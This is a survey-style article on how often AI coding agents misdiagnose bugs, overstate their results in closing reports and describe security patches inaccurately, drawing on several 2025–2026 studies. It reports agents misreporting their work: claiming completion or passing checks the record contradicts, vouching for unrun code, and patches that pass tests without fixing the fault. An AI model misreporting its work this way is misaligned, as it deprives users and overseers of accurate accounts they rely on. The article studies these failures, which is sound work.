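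The biggest limitation for a reviewer is that the set mixes explanations of working patches with explanations of failed ones. A system that cannot fix a bug has often misunderstood it, and a project that runs its tests would discard many of those patches before anyone read the explanation. A reviewer would most like to know how often the explanation is wrong when the patch is right, but Nguyen Tung and colleagues do not report that figure, or any breakdown by whether the patch was correct. They argue that an incorrect explanation is a warning that the patch is unreliable. JacksonCore-8 illustrates this, but a single example can't establish how often patches with incorrect explanations are unreliable.

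ReInFix's lower rate may partly reflect GPT-4o's greater ability. But the systems also work differently and contributed different numbers of explanations, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the model. ThinkRepair and MORepair used the same model, and their rates still differed by almost nine percentage points on Defects4J.

### Testing what a model understands

A model's prose is only one sign of what it has understood. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, asked models for things that a computer could check. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 832 bugs from Defects4J. The models saw the functions that the developers had changed and some of the project's tests, but they had no tools and could not explore the rest of the code. Along with a patch, each model had to complete one of three tasks:

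- **Pick out the failing tests.** The model received the tests related to the faulty code and had to say which ones the bug caused to fail. Claude identified exactly the right tests for 23.0% of bugs, DeepSeek for 33.2% and GPT-5 for 40.9%.
- **Trace the program.** The model predicted which lines the failing tests would run, both before and after its own patch. The researchers examined the 44 worst predictions, and 39 of them went wrong around a branch, where the program chooses between paths.
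- **Write a new test.** A valid test had to fail on the buggy program and pass on the developers' fixed version. Only 30.5% of Claude's tests, 34.6% of DeepSeek's and 48.4% of GPT-5's did both.

In Mockito-22, for example, a function compares two objects. The developers' fix made it return "equal" immediately when given the same object twice. Claude's test only tried comparisons with `null`, which the buggy function already handled correctly, so it could not expose the bug. Of 185 invalid tests that the researchers classified, 46 left out a condition needed to trigger the bug. Another nine failed on the developers' version but passed on the model's own patch. When a model submits such a test with its patch, the passing test makes the patch look correct, but both rest on the same misunderstanding.

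Cai and colleagues also examined 812 of the patches by hand and found errors in 590 (72.7%). The counts below add up their results for the three models and three tasks.

| Error in the patch | Patches | Share of the 590 |
|---|---|---|
| Edits code that did not cause the bug | 271 | 45.9% |
| Edits the faulty code but takes the wrong approach | 109 | 18.5% |
| Does not compile, for instance because it uses a name that does not exist | 90 | 15.3% |
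| Repairs only part of the bug | 52 | 8.8% |
| Sets a condition too broadly or too narrowly | 20 | 3.4% |
| Misuses an existing function | 15 | 2.5% |
| Adds conditions that the fix does not need | 14 | 2.4% |
| Handles only the case that the tests exercise | 12 | 2.0% |
| Other | 7 | 1.2% |

A third of the patches examined (271 of 812) changed code that was not responsible for the bug, even though the prompts contained only functions that the developers had edited. About one in six of the 590 faulty patches passed every test. In Chart-17, a charting program failed when copying an empty data series. Claude's patch added a special case for empty series, while the developers rewrote how the program copied any series.

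These are errors in patches, and the researchers did not grade written diagnoses. A model could describe the right cause and then edit the wrong line. The sample also includes repeated attempts at the same bugs, so 72.7% is not the share of bugs the models failed to repair.

### Do better diagnoses lead to better fixes?

In Cai and colleagues' results, models tended to show a better understanding of a bug when their patches fixed it. GPT-5's average F1 for picking out the failing tests was 0.607 when its patch passed the developers' tests and 0.214 when it failed. Claude's scores were 0.482 and 0.195, and DeepSeek's were 0.445 and 0.180. The differences in tracing were much smaller. On the buggy code, Claude scored 0.751 when its patch passed and 0.714 when it failed, excluding patches that did not compile or timed out. Of the new tests DeepSeek wrote, 50.0% were valid when its patch passed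 and 25.8% when it failed.

The association between understanding a bug and fixing it had many exceptions. Depending on the model, 45.7% to 67.7% of the new tests that came with passing patches were invalid. The association also doesn't prove that understanding helps, because models tend to both understand and fix the easier bugs. The researchers make no causal claim.

One comparison in the study gives slightly better evidence of cause and effect, because the models received the same faulty functions and failing tests in both tasks. When Claude traced the program before writing a patch, 37.0% of its patches passed, compared with 35.2% when it wrote the patch first and new tests afterwards. The figures were 48.4% and 37.3% for DeepSeek, and 55.9% and 46.5% for GPT-5. Tracing first may have helped, though each model answered only once per bug and the gain for Claude was small.

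Stronger evidence comes from giving agents a diagnosis. Smytzek and Eberlein (2026), in *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*, built a tool called FORECAST that compares runs of passing and failing tests. It adds to the bug report a short sequence of conditions and data movements that explains where the failing runs diverge. With the diagnosis, the share of issues that agents resolved rose from 48.5% to 70.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 31.2% to 56.1% for the open-weight model Qwen3.5. Agents that already ran the same tests improved too, which suggests they often had the evidence they needed but had not worked out the cause from it.

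### Newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the hand-labelling of repair explanations with the leading models of 2026. The closest measurement is of the diagnoses that agents reached while working. *SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6, on finding and fixing a real bug in each of 200 web applications. The agents knew only which part of the product to examine. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna then read the records of 14 of the agents and compared each record with a description based on the developers' fix.

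On average, the agents recognised the faulty behaviour in 50.0% of runs and also identified the root cause in 43.8%. They therefore failed to diagnose the bug in about 12% of the runs where they noticed it. In one run, GLM 5.3 Flash saw that the search engine SearXNG displayed "&" incorrectly in its suggestions. It blamed the browser's encoding of the query, but the fault was in how the server prepared text for the page. In another, Qwen 3.8 Flash reproduced a failed attempt to merge two authors in the audiobook program Audiobookshelf. It blamed a case-sensitive search, but the program was inserting a duplicate entry.

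The same results give a rough idea of how often agents fix a bug without a correct diagnosis. Agents recognised the bug, diagnosed it and passed the test for its repair in 41.0% of runs. Across all runs, regardless of diagnosis, the average pass rate on that test was between 47% and 49%, depending on which agent is excluded to leave 14. So between 13% and 17% of successful repairs came from runs that Luna did not credit with every earlier step. Some of those agents may have repaired the bug while misunderstanding it. Luna, which was also one of the models tested, may also have missed correct diagnoses.

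Yao and colleagues gave five of the agents detailed bug descriptions that covered what went wrong and what should have happened, as a good bug report would. The agents fixed at least 96% of the bugs. Wrong diagnoses are probably much less common under those conditions than among the 1,756 older explanations, although a working fix doesn't guarantee an accurate explanation.

Models may also be good at finding the right place to edit when they can see more of the project. In *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 900 attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, of which 243 failed, and suggest that models may excel at locating faults. Cai and colleagues found that models from two of the same families were weak at this, but those models had only isolated functions and no bug report.

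The reported error rate also depends on how strictly evaluators judge a diagnosis. In *LLM-Based Automated Diagnosis Of Integration Test Failures At Google* (2026), three experienced developers reviewed a tool's diagnoses of 71 failed tests from 39 teams and counted 64 (90.14%) as successful. A diagnosis succeeded if its conclusion, or any log line it selected as relevant, gave accurate context for the root cause. This means a diagnosis with a wrong conclusion could succeed if it selected the right log line. The tool also diagnosed failures rather than explaining fixes.

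An AI agent can misdiagnose a fault even when it has enough evidence to identify it. In *RoboDx* (2026), a benchmark of faults in robot software, an agent chooses which measurements to make and then names the fault. Claude Opus gave 52 wrong answers, and in 46 of those cases its measurements were already enough to single out the true fault. Of the 52 wrong answers, 37 contradicted one of its own observations. In 18 of those 37, the answer implied a different outcome from the one it had seen, such as a completed mission when the mission had failed.

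## What do agents' closing reports overstate?

Agents mostly overstate how much their work achieved. Typically an agent does edit the code, run some tests or push a commit, but then claims more than those steps established. Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of 435 randomly sampled work reports (37.2%), which included both closing reports and accounts given partway through a conversation. They also sorted a separate set of 339 false or unsupported claims by type, and 235 (69.3%) overstated the success of the work.

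### Where the reports come from

In *SWE-chat* (2026), Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues collected logs of real sessions between developers and coding agents. Developers opt in by installing a tool that saves their prompts and the agent's replies and commands alongside the project's commits. The dataset therefore overrepresents early adopters working on public code, and sessions that developers abandoned may have left no log. Nearly all of the data also involves Claude models. They wrote 94.9% of the annotated responses in the 5,785 sessions from early 2026 that Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*.

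Tang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to search these sessions and 14,789 from another source for episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.6% of the 16,118 episodes. Yang and colleagues started from 1,221 of these annotations and kept a case only if the user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted or corrected the error. After they excluded claims that the records could not settle, 339 claims from 258 cases remained. Two authors coded the claims independently, with an average kappa of 0.757 across the categories.

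The 37.2% comes from a different sample. The researchers drew 500 sessions at random and took one report from each where they could. They dropped 16 reports that were not about work and 16 whose scope they could not decide, leaving 435. One researcher compared each report with the earlier conversation and the command log, and another verified the labels. This is a weaker check than having two people label the reports separately.

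Of the 162 reports with an unfaithful claim, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. Most claims were accurate, though. The researchers tested a detector on 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports, and the detector's published accuracy figures imply that 484 of those claims (20.5%) were unfaithful. At least 336 of the 484 must have come from the 57 reports with three or more, so about an eighth of the reports contained more than two thirds of the unfaithful claims.

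The 37.2% rate comes from a sample that covers every kind of work developers gave the agents, not just bug fixes. Debugging accounted for only 12.1% of prompts in a later, larger version of the dataset. The rate may also be too low, because a report counts as having no unfaithful claim if its only doubtful claim remained unresolved. Yang and colleagues present the rate as a description of their sample, not an estimate for the whole dataset.

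It is unclear whether misreporting is becoming more common. Tang and colleagues found that it made up a rising share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, while the number of episodes per user message fell. When they analysed code-editor and command-line sessions separately, the rise was not statistically significant in either group. Misreporting is more common in command-line episodes (26.7%) than in code-editor episodes (20.4%), and command-line sessions became a larger part of the data over time, which may explain some of the rise.

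### The eleven kinds of false claim

Yang and colleagues sorted the 339 claims into four categories with eleven subtypes. The subtype counts add up to more than 339 because some claims have two labels.

| Category | Subtype | Claims | The error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success (235) | Overstated completeness | 110 | Claims that everything is finished when a required part is missing |
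| | Overstated condition handling | 71 | Promises behaviour in a situation that the code does not handle |
| | Intermediate results as functional proof | 56 | Treats an edit or a limited check as proof that the feature works |
| Misreported observations (45) | Misreported check outcomes | 21 | Gives a verdict that the check did not return |
| | Misreported action history | 13 | Misstates whether or when the agent did something, or what it changed |
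| | Misreported quantities | 11 | Gives a wrong number or misreads a statistic |
| Faulty technical explanations (42) | Unsupported causal explanations | 25 | Presents a guess about a cause as established |
| | Incorrect technical rules | 17 | Misstates how a tool or program behaves |
| Misattributed evidence (28) | Wrong object | 13 | Credits work on one feature or service to another |
| | Wrong version | 12 | Credits work on one version of the code to another |
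| | Wrong source | 3 | Misstates where information came from |

The 69.3% figure for overstated success may be inflated because Yang and colleagues found the claims through challenges and admissions. Users who try a feature and see it fail will probably complain, but they can easily miss a wrong file count. The researchers acknowledge that this method may distort the frequencies, and they give no breakdown by category for the random sample.

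The 25 unsupported causal explanations resemble the wrong bug diagnoses discussed above. In one case, a program played no sound, and a preliminary assessment suggested that one audio component might not be receiving data. The agent then reported as fact that this component caused the silence. Its replacement code compiled, but that only showed the code was valid. Later tests bypassed a whole chain of components, so they couldn't isolate the cause either.

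### Three reports of success

In the first case, the agent had to add a merge to an existing pull request. It merged the changes, ran 225 tests that all passed, pushed a branch and wrote "Done." But the pull request came from a contributor's *fork*, a separate copy of the project, and the agent had pushed to a new branch in the main project, so the pull request had not changed. The tests checked how the merged code behaved on the agent's machine, not where the agent had pushed it.

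The user noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent first tried pushing to the expected branch name, which changed nothing, then found the mistake and sent the same commit to the fork. The code was ready when the agent wrote "Done", so rerunning the tests would not have exposed the problem, but checking the latest commit on the pull request would have.

The second case concerned a database. A *key* identifies a row in a table, and a *composite* key uses several columns to do so. An *index* helps the database find rows quickly. The task required the same indexes on new, rebuilt and recovered tables. Two tests that checked for matching indexes passed, and the agent announced, "All tasks complete." But the code stopped early if a table's key was already composite. This constructed sketch shows the pattern:

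```python
def migrate(table):
    if has_composite_key(table):
        return
    make_key_composite(table)
    ensure_indexes(table)
```

For a table that already has a composite key but has lost its indexes, the function returns before it reaches the last line. The passing tests showed that the indexes matched in the cases they covered, but they did not cover this one. Unlike the misplaced commit, this error was visible in the code, and someone found it by rereading the source. A user might have taken much longer to notice, because a missing index usually slows a database without causing an error.

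In the third case, a plugin for the coding tool OpenCode froze at startup. The agent rebuilt it and tested it separately with a *mock* client, which imitates the real one. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that it should "start normally". The plugin froze again on the user's next attempt. The agent had not tried it with OpenCode's actual services. Yang and colleagues suggest that a faithful report would have given the result of the mock test and said that startup in OpenCode still needed checking.

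Correcting a false report takes some effort. In the 286 cases that Yang and colleagues could trace, users sent a median of three further messages, and the agent spent a median of 5.6 minutes responding and running commands. The averages were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.3% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.9% in other sessions. But the software was often still broken, so the false report may not have caused all of the dissatisfaction.

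### When "tests passed" is true

In the database and plugin cases, the tests missed the situation that mattered. A test can also exercise the right function and pass for the wrong reason. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) gives an example from Django, a web framework. Programs often hold text in memory before displaying it, and a *flush* sends it immediately. Django wraps a command's output in an object whose `flush()` did nothing, and the task was to make it work.

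The project's test for the fix, which Gao summarises as follows, uses a fake output that records whether anything has flushed it:

```python
stdout.write('Working...')
stdout.flush()
stdout.write('OK')
assert underlying_flush.called
```

Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open-weight model, left `flush()` broken and made every `write()` flush the output instead, so the two writes in the test triggered a flush and the last line passed. When Gao cleared the record after a write and then called `flush()`, no flush reached the output. The patch also caused an error when writing to outputs that accept text but have no flush function, which used to work.

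| Version | Project's test | `flush()` reaches the output | Works with outputs that have no flush function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | Fails | No | Yes |
| Developers' fix | Passes | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen's patch | Passes | No | No |
| Devstral's patch | Passes | Yes | Yes |

Qwen produced this patch in two runs and claimed a fix both times. Checking the log would confirm its claim that the test had passed, and the patch also passed the other project tests Gao had selected. Devstral Small 2, another small open-weight model, repaired `flush()` correctly and got the same test result. A reader therefore can't tell the good patch from the bad one from the test result, and has to examine what the test measures.

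In another Django task, Devstral claimed a fix although the requested tests had never run. Its edit used a name it had not imported, in a function that the test program calls at startup, so the program crashed before it reached either test. Gao temporarily restored the original function during startup so that the tests could run, and both failed. Three attempts by Qwen also prevented the tests from starting, but Qwen did not claim to have fixed the bug. These are single examples from weak models, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

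Agents also misread the output of checks that did run. In one case collected by Yang and colleagues, an agent ran Biome, a tool that finds formatting errors and other problems in code, and kept only the lines containing "Checked". The remaining line gave the number of files and showed that Biome had applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean", but Biome can print the "Checked" line even when it has found errors, and a later check found one. In another case, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". But the health check had examined an older commit, and the new version had not started yet.

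### The AgentSWE audit

*AgentSWE*, the benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, audited the final reports from 75 runs. In 50 runs the coding agent built a new agent from scratch, and in 25 it tried to improve an existing one. Of the 75 runs, 61 ended with a report. The auditors compared each report with the record of commands, the delivered files and the feedback the coding agent had received. AI tools proposed labels, which the auditors then reviewed.

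| | New agents | Improved agents | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Final reports | 42 | 19 | 61 |
| Reports claiming completion | 23 | 17 | 40 |
| Completion claims contradicted by the record | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Reports admitting partial completion or failure | 19 | 2 | 21 |
| Admissions contradicted by the record | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The record contradicted nine of the 61 reports (14.8%), or nine of the 40 that claimed completion (22.5%). These rates are lower than the 37.2% in the random sample partly because the audit used the narrower rule described earlier.

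In four of the six contradicted reports about new agents, the coding agent vouched for code whose final version had never been run. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, reported that its program produced the required output for both practice cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. The other two reports contradicted feedback that the coding agent had already received. Qwen3.6 said that its web-research agent was complete and that all its citations led to real sources, one round after an evaluator had scored both practice cases at 5 out of 100 and found no matching citations.

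Another report described work missing from the delivered product. GPT-5.5 worked on an agent over several rounds, and the benchmark delivered the version from the third round because it had scored best. The report described safer file-writing and other features from the fourth. The delivered file was identical to the one GPT-5.5 had started with, so these features would look to its recipient like the phantom changes in pull requests.

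A completion report could be among the 31 that were not contradicted even if the product worked poorly, because failures on the hidden test cases did not count against a report. Only three of the 50 newly built agents scored above 50 out of 100 on those tests, so at least 14 of the 17 uncontradicted completion reports about new agents must describe products that scored 50 or less. Some of those reports may have been fair accounts of limited testing, but a user would still have received an agent that did much less than the requirement asked for.

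### Reading a report that admits a gap

Reports that admit a failure seem more reliable. If admissions made no difference, all nine contradicted reports would fall among the 40 completion reports only about 1.6% of the time. But only 21 reports admitted a failure, and finding no contradictions among them is compatible with a true rate as high as 13%. The reports also come from only five models, and 19 of the 21 admissions came from building new agents, a task at which the models often failed, so the pattern may be different for bug fixes in real projects.

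An agent that writes "the second test still fails" has probably seen the test fail, and it has little reason to invent the failure. It is also claiming less than if it had reported success, so there is less for the record to contradict. But neither reason makes the rest of its report more reliable. An agent can correctly admit that it didn't test on Windows and wrongly claim that every test passed on Linux. The audit found no such mixture, but 100 of the 162 affected reports in the random sample contained more than one unfaithful claim.

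A vague hedge tells the user less than a statement of what the agent did not test. The agent that tested the OpenCode plugin with a mock client wrote that it "should" start normally and asked the user to try again, but also assured them that it would not freeze. If the agent had written that it had not tested the plugin inside OpenCode, the user would have known what to check.

An agent can say specifically why it stopped and still leave out much of what the next person needs. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents repair tasks with obstacles, such as a source folder they had no permission to change, and a tool for asking a person for help. According to a language model grader, almost all of the requests named the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7% only partly described how far the agent had got and what it had verified. Someone who takes over from such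 a request still has to read the diff and run the tests to find out whether the finished part works.

Agents could also avoid false claims by saying very little, but their reports would be less useful. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent reported adding a tooltip, a short explanation that appears when the user points at something, in seven places. In one of them, a button on a chart, it had imported the tooltip code but never displayed the tooltip. Withdrawing the whole claim would remove the error but also hide the work the agent had done. The better correction keeps the places where the agent did add the tooltip and names the button as unfinished.

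## What do descriptions of security fixes claim or leave out?

A description of a security fix can claim a protection that the patch doesn't provide, or leave out a change that affects legitimate users. AI-written patches commonly fail in each of these ways. In two studies, 29% and 23% of the patches that passed functional tests, which check that the program still works, remained vulnerable to a known attack. The researchers scored only the patches, so these figures don't measure how often descriptions were false.

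### Why "this fixes the vulnerability" is hard to check

A report of an ordinary bug usually gives an input and the wrong result it produces, so a reviewer can check a claimed fix by running the program on that input. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. The claim "this fixes the vulnerability" covers every input an attacker might try, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

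Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, define the task precisely for *broken access control*, the kind of flaw that lets people read or change things they have no right to. For each request *q* that a web application receives, they compare the decision its designers intended, *P*(*q*), with the decision the code makes, here *C*(*q*). Each decision is either "allow" or "deny", so there are two sets of mistakes:

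> Vuln = all *q* with *P*(*q*) = deny and *C*(*q*) = allow
>
> Over = all *q* with *P*(*q*) = allow and *C*(*q*) = deny

A correct repair removes from Vuln every request that exploits the reported flaw and adds no requests to Over. The one-line patch to `upload_path` leaves a request for `/etc/passwd` in Vuln and adds a request for `notes..txt` to Over. A typical description claims that the attack no longer works (Vuln) and that nothing else has changed (Over). Each claim covers a whole set of requests, and a test can try only some of them.

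Functional tests are little help with the first claim because they mostly send requests that the program should allow, and the vulnerable version usually passes them too. Liu and colleagues ran each functional test they wrote on the unpatched application and confirmed that it passed, so a patch that did nothing would also have passed.

To test a claim that a patch fixes a vulnerability, researchers run a *proof of concept*, a program or input that carries out a known attack. Even if the patch blocks that attack, a slightly different one may still work. Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, measured how often this happens using 178 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. They looked for variants of each attack by *fuzzing*, which runs a program on large numbers of automatically varied inputs. Two repair agents produced 349 patches that stopped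 the original attack and passed the project's tests. After 12 hours of fuzzing per bug, 44 of these patches (12.6%) had failed to stop at least one variant.

Those C and C++ bugs cause crashes that a tool can detect, but when access control fails, the program returns another person's record without an error. Whoever checks the fix also has to know the intended policy, which Liu and colleagues note that web applications rarely document. Suppose a description claims that "only the owner can now delete a record". To judge whether that fix is right, a reviewer has to know whether administrators should also be able to delete records.

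### Protection that the patch does not provide

In *Why LLMs Fail*, Al-Maamari (2026) ran Google's Gemini Flash model five times on each of 64 vulnerabilities in Java projects to generate patches. The paper gives the model's version as both 2.0 and 3.0. One run timed out, leaving 319 patches.

| Outcome | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the attack and passes all functional tests | 79 | 24.8% |
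| Passes all functional tests but remains exploitable | 33 | 10.3% |
| Blocks the attack but fails functional tests | 1 | 0.3% |
| Remains exploitable and fails functional tests | 164 | 51.4% |
| Does not compile | 42 | 13.2% |

The 33 patches in the second row are the most dangerous, because a project that relies on its ordinary tests would accept them. They make up 10.3% of all the patches, but a reviewer who looks only at the 112 that passed every functional test would find that they make up 29%.

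The results varied by type of flaw. Input validation flaws occur when a program doesn't properly check that outside data has an acceptable form before using it. None of the 40 patches for these flaws fixed the vulnerability, although 95% compiled and on average they passed about 94% of the functional tests. Path traversal patches succeeded 20% of the time. For permission flaws, 7 of 20 patches (35%) passed every functional test but remained exploitable. Each group covers only four to eight vulnerabilities, with five attempts at each, so the exact rates could easily differ in another sample.

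Al-Maamari's prompt told the model to return only code, without explanations or comments, so there were no descriptions to grade. The description "fixes the vulnerability" would have been false for any of the 33 patches. The study does not show that a model would have written something like that, and a more careful one might have described only the check it added.

Newer models also produce patches that pass functional tests but do not fix the vulnerability. Liu and colleagues tested eight language models and two coding agents on 46 access-control vulnerabilities from six web applications. Of the 2,735 patches that applied cleanly and built, 2,513 passed the functional tests, and 588 of those (23%) did not block the attack. This total includes many patches that models wrote in a single reply after seeing only a few files. The full agents did better, with Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.8)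 repairing 79.0% of the vulnerabilities on average and Codex (running GPT-5.5) repairing 76.8%.

One failed patch shows why comparing a description with its diff may not be enough. XWiki is a program for running wikis, and one of its flaws (CVE-2021-32620; each CVE number identifies one publicly listed vulnerability) involved re-enabling accounts that should have stayed disabled. The model Kimi K2.7-Code added this test:

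```java
userObject.getIntValue("disabled", 0) == 1
```

But XWiki has no `disabled` property. It stores an account's state in a property called `active`, where 0 means disabled. The lookup presumably falls back to the 0 in the call, which never equals 1, so the check blocks nobody. Liu and colleagues do not report what Kimi wrote about the patch. If it had written "The function now checks whether the account is disabled", a reviewer would have found a line in the diff that seemed to do that. The definition that shows the mistake is in another file, which Kimi had not received either.

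Other patches protect one route to the flaw and miss another. Of the 588 patches that passed functional tests but didn't block the attack, 45.9% left at least one of the affected operations without any new check. *PATCHEVAL* (2025), a benchmark of real vulnerabilities, includes a similar case. The developers' fix tightened the checks on a setting called `api_key_file` in two places, the global configuration and the one for OpsGenie, an alerting service. Every model and agent tested on it omitted the global check. "Adds validation for `api_key_file`" would be true of a patch that covered only OpsGenie, but a reader couldn't tell from it that the setting was still unprotected in the global configuration.

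### Stopping the crash or removing the cause

Some patches block every attack that researchers try but leave the underlying fault in place. A *symptom fix* might skip a read past the end of a list, while a *root-cause fix* corrects the code that calculated the wrong position. If other parts of the program use the same wrong position, the symptom fix leaves them exposed.

Wang and colleagues compared Codex with Kumushi, a repair agent they built to look for the root cause, and ran both on GPT-5.2. The two did almost equally well on the automated checks. Codex produced patches that passed the PoC, the project's tests and the fuzzing for 86.0% of the 178 bugs, and Kumushi did so for 85.4%. Three raters then judged these 305 patches without knowing which tool had produced each one. They classified 248 as root-cause fixes and 57 (18.7%) as symptom fixes, of which 34 came from Codex and 23 from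 Kumushi.

For 144 bugs, both tools produced a patch that passed every check. The raters preferred Kumushi's patch for 68 bugs and Codex's for 39, and judged the two equivalent for 37. A gap that large would be unlikely if the raters had no real preference (*p* = 0.0065). The raters were graduate students in software security, not the projects' developers, and they agreed only moderately on the root-cause labels (kappas of 0.57 and 0.62). Still, nearly a fifth of the patches that passed three kinds of automated check seemed to leave the real defect in place.

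The word "fixes" is ambiguous for a patch like this. It could mean that the patch stops the reported crash, which would be accurate, or that it corrects the root cause, which would not. A reader can check a more specific description, such as "rejects malformed files", against the code, and one of the study's cases shows how that description could be wrong.

One case involves a flaw in libsndfile, a library that reads audio files. In one WAV format, the sound data comes in blocks. After the first 4 bytes per channel, the decoder reads the rest of a block in steps of 4 bytes per channel, which works only if the remaining length divides evenly. A malicious file can declare a block size that doesn't meet this condition. For example, a 20-byte stereo block leaves 12 bytes after the first 8. The decoder needs 8 bytes per step, so its second step goes past the end of the data, and a suitably crafted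 file can make the program write outside its allotted memory.

While working on the bug, Codex stated the correct fix, to check the division when the program first opens the file, but dropped the idea after reading more of the surrounding code. Its patch rejects only blocks shorter than 8 bytes (in stereo) and adds guards inside the decoding loop to stop writes that would overrun. The 20-byte block would still get through, though the guards should prevent the damage. Kumushi's patch checks the division and returns an error for the malformed file.

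| | Codex's reasoning | Codex's patch | Kumushi's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects a block that is too short | Not reported | Yes | Yes |
| Rejects a block that doesn't divide evenly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Guards each write in the loop | Not reported | Yes | No |

Wang and colleagues do not quote any description Codex gave with the patch. If Codex had summarised its earlier reasoning instead of its final code, it would have claimed a phantom change. The case at least shows that an agent's account of a fix can include the right check when the diff does not.

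Codex's freedom to explore helped in another case. A flaw in the compiler of mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language, caused a crash far from the flaw itself. Kumushi only added a check at the point of the crash. Codex wrote a tool to inspect the compiled program, found that an instruction had grown by one byte after the compiler had already set a jump to it, and repaired the compiler.

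### Behaviour changes that a description can miss

Security patches often restrict what a program accepts, so they can easily turn away legitimate users too. In Al-Maamari's study, 143 of the 319 patches (44.8%) used the wrong repair strategy and also changed how the program behaved. All 143 failed functional tests, so a project that ran its tests would notice the change. But the median patch passed 99.9% of the tests that the developers' fix passed, so nearly 50 of the patches with functional failures failed only about one test in a thousand. A description that promised "no change to existing behaviour" would be wrong about those patches, though only slightly as measured by the tests.

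*PATCHEVAL* includes a patch with a much more serious side effect. The flaw, CVE-2022-46146, let an attacker get past a login by tampering with a *cache*, a store of earlier results that saves the program from repeating work. The program looks up each result with a *key*, which included the user's password. The model's patch removed the password from the key. This stopped the PoC but disrupted normal logins, probably because the program could no longer tell apart results for different passwords. The unit tests failed. A project that ran only the PoC would have accepted the patch, and the description "prevents cache poisoning" would have left out its most important effect on users.

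Liu and colleagues found that 169 patches, or 8.1% of those that blocked the attack, also broke legitimate use. Some denied everyone access. The researchers caught these failures with a functional test they wrote for each vulnerability, covering the feature the patch was meant to protect. They point out that projects' own tests rarely cover those features and user roles, so a maintainer would probably miss some of the same failures.

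People make this mistake too. OpenEMR is a system for managing medical records, and its patient portal let one patient open another's appointment by changing a number in the request. In August 2022, the developers added a check that searched the patient's own appointments for the requested one. PHP, the language they used, numbers lists from 0, and its search function returns the position of the match. The new code treated that position as a yes-or-no answer, and 0 counts as "no" in PHP, so patients could lose access to the first appointment on their list. OpenEMR corrected the check almost two years later.

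In March 2023, OpenEMR's developers restricted who could write prescriptions. Their patch checked for the permission value `prescriptions`, but the system used `rx`, so the patch also blocked doctors. A user reported the problem in May under the title "Physician Can't Fill Up Prescriptions", and the developers replaced the value the next day. Of the 46 official patches in the study, five failed the attack test, the functional test or both. In both OpenEMR cases, the developers evidently did not know about the side effect, so even a careful commit message would not have disclosed it.

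Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, studied patches for software with a language model inside it. Some of the flaws let an attacker get the model to write a harmful command that the program then runs. On average, 72.3% of the patches passed either the security tests or the functional tests but not both. The figure comes from an analysis of failures, so it may apply only to the patches that failed, and it does not show how many passed each type of test.

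Wang and colleagues' raters also found edits unrelated to the bug, such as reformatted code or changes to neighbouring functions, in 76 of the 305 patches (24.9%). These edits were about as common in root-cause fixes as in symptom fixes, so they are not a sign of a bad repair. But they give a reviewer more to read, and the description can omit them.

Sometimes the extra change is valuable. In 2023, the developers of Apache InLong, a system for moving data between programs, fixed a flaw that let users delete, stop or restart other users' data sources. When Liu and colleagues had language models patch the same flaw, many also protected `forceDelete`, a related operation that the vulnerability report did not mention. It removes every source in a given group and data stream. The researchers then found that `forceDelete` lacked the same check and that an attacker could exploit it. This second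 flaw received its own CVE number, and the maintainers released a fix in June 2026.

The researchers noticed the extra protection when they compared the operations each patch covered. They do not report whether any model mentioned it. A description that listed only the three known operations would have understated the patch's scope, as some agents' pull requests do, and hidden evidence of an undiscovered vulnerability. A sentence such as "`forceDelete` had no ownership check either, so this patch adds one" would have alerted the maintainers that the released versions were still exposed.

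### Cases where someone checked the text

There is much less evidence about whether the text is accurate. *How Humans, Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests* (2026) covers how often and in what form pull requests refer to vulnerabilities, but leaves to future work whether those references make incorrect or unsupported claims, especially in pull requests written by AI. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* covers 675 security pull requests by agents and measures the quality of their commit messages. Message quality had only a limited effect on whether maintainers accepted a pull request or how long they took, and they merged many flawed ones. A well-written message can still be false, so this result does not show how many messages were accurate.

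One checked case comes from curl, a widely used program and library for transferring data. In late October 2026, one of its maintainers enrolled the project in OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans open-source software for vulnerabilities. On 5 November, the project received 45 reports of claimed vulnerabilities, many with proposed patches. In daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, a maintainer gives the team's verdicts:

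| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Confirmed as a vulnerability | 5 |
| A bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report claimed that curl's existing method was unsafe and recommended replacing it. According to the maintainer, the existing method was the proper one, and the replacement would have introduced the vulnerability that the report warned about. The post does not show the code involved. The report's text and its recommended change seem to have been consistent, so comparing them would not have exposed the error, and finding it required knowing how curl should behave.

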